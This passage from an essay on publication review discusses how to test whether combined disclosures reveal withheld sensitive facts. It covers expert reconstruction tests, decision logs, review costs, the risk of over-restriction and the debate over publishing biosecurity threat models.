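**An independent expert can try to reconstruct the withheld fact** from the baseline, the earlier disclosures and the draft. The publisher knows the answer and can mark the result right or wrong, as the Personal Genome Project did with Sweeney's names. Several experts working separately are a much better test than one, because a single expert guessing among five stages would be right one time in five, while three would all guess correctly less than 1% of the time.

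A comparison group makes the test more useful. Suppose ten experts work without the draft and ten with it. If two of the first group and eight of the second name C4, the draft reveals the stage. If eight in each group name it, experts could already identify the stage without the draft, so cutting details would protect little and make the draft less informative. The test is of little use unless the publisher is prepared to restore a detail after the second result.

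Failure to reconstruct the fact is weaker evidence than success. If none of ten experts succeeds, the true success rate for similar experts could still be as high as about 26%, and a determined group would have more time. The test also covers only facts that the publisher knows it is withholding, so the reviewer should also ask the experts what they now believe that isn't stated in any single document.

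The test has to take place under secure conditions, because an expert who succeeds has produced the information the publisher wanted to withhold. The experts' notes and answers need the same protection as that information. Whoever runs the test should communicate with the experts only in writing, as Livermore did with its young physicists, to avoid giving them hints.

Reviewers should record the reason for each removal. Atanda and colleagues recommend that institutions log their decisions and reasons, and consider publishing summaries with identifying details removed. When the concern is a combination of disclosures, a useful entry would name the removed item, the earlier disclosure it would combine with, the reader the reviewer had in mind and the result of the reconstruction test. These details cover most of what Judge Tatel wanted the government to say about its detainees. The entry should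 also give a date for reconsidering the decision. Having to write all this down will make it harder for a reviewer to remove something merely because one colleague was uneasy.

The complete log would be the publisher's most dangerous document, because it would list and explain every sensitive connection. Very few people should see it. The public version could give the number of removals, their broad categories and how many the reviewers later reversed.

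The sequence works best if the publisher starts before its first report. In the example, by September the company could not take back its March statement. It could only run the fifth test again for no scientific reason, or drop the list of tests and leave outsiders unable to see what it had checked. Deciding in March to use the same list of tests in every report would have prevented the problem. The company could also have set a yearly limit, an idea from differential privacy, requiring for example that all its reports together leave at least 30 of the 480 combinations open. This would be cruder than the limit in differential privacy, since nothing guarantees that the bits measure the danger.

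### What a review costs

RAND's forms take about an hour and a half to fill in the first time. Reading 8,780 pairs at a minute each would take 146 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and the reconstruction test would need vetted experts, a secure place to work and somebody to mark the answers. A large AI company can do all this for a major report, but a university laboratory probably can't, so requiring it of everyone would discourage many small publishers from publishing.

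Over-restriction is the greater danger. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the 8,780 pairs are dangerous. A reviewer who catches all five but also flags 2% of the harmless pairs will flag about 180 pairs, about 175 of them harmless. If the publisher removes something for every flag, about 97% of its removals will protect nobody. Dangerous combinations are presumably rare, so even a low error rate can make most flags false. A flag from the pair test should therefore lead to a reconstruction test before any deletion.

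In its 2007 principles, NSABB said that any restriction on communicating research should be "the rare exception rather than the rule". It also listed milder options than deletion, including adding context, delaying publication until a defined condition is met, and separating the worrying material from the useful science. A reviewer who finds two disclosures that are sensitive together can usually also remove just the one readers will miss least.

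Secrecy also makes work harder for people trying to reduce the risk. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of biosecurity experts' views published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, one expert found it surprisingly difficult, on entering the field, even to define the problem. Another pointed out that independent researchers who discover a vulnerability need guidelines, because they have nothing comparable to the classification guide that government contractors follow.

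### The case for not publishing threat models

Some biosecurity specialists would rather avoid this kind of review. A reviewer who looks for dangerous combinations has to construct many threat models, which are accounts of how an attack might happen. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) argue in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for newcomers to the field, that discussing such models will often do more harm than good. Alexanian is the IBBIS staff member who later described the tiers for the protein-design data.

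They give several reasons for caution about disclosure. Engineers can usually fix a software flaw, but a weakness in human biology may be vastly harder to fix. Defenders often wouldn't act differently if they knew the details of a threat, because measures such as better indoor air and protective equipment work against many threats at once. Someone else may eventually publish the idea, but that could take years, and the delay is useful. One disclosure also doesn't prevent another, so the risk "could be cumulative".

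They illustrate the value of delay with an invented weapon design that accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over 30 years. If nobody discusses it, others will rediscover it after ten years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Publishing it today extends the exposure to 30 years, an increase of half. They conclude that this adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a catastrophe.

That last step does not follow from their figures. Half of 5% of the risk is 2.5% of the risk, which equals 2.5 percentage points only if a catastrophe was already certain. If the total risk over 30 years were 10%, the design would account for 0.5 points and early publication would add 0.25. That is a tenth of what they claim, but it is still large for a single disclosure, so their point holds. The example also leaves out any benefit to defenders. Publishing would reduce the risk from this design if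 it led defenders to cut the yearly danger by more than a third, which the authors think unlikely for many biological threats.

Bakerlee and Alexanian also doubt that a small trusted group solves the problem, because vetting is hard and some vetted people have turned out to be dangerous. This is an objection to the reconstruction test, in which outside experts deliberately try to piece together dangerous information. The test seems easier to defend when they are trying to recover a fact the publisher already holds, because the publisher can stop them once they have it. The open question at the end of the test is riskier, since it invites them to find things nobody had thought of, and a cautious publisher might leave it out.

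Their position allows for threat claims. They think it fairly safe to discuss a hypothetical virus in terms of its effects, without speculating about the biology, which is close to stating consequences and omitting means. They judged the published tests of AI models, as of March 2024, to be fairly responsible, because the tests concerned known ways of misusing biology and could lead directly to better safeguards. They also agree with an imagined critic that so much caution is awful for clear thinking.
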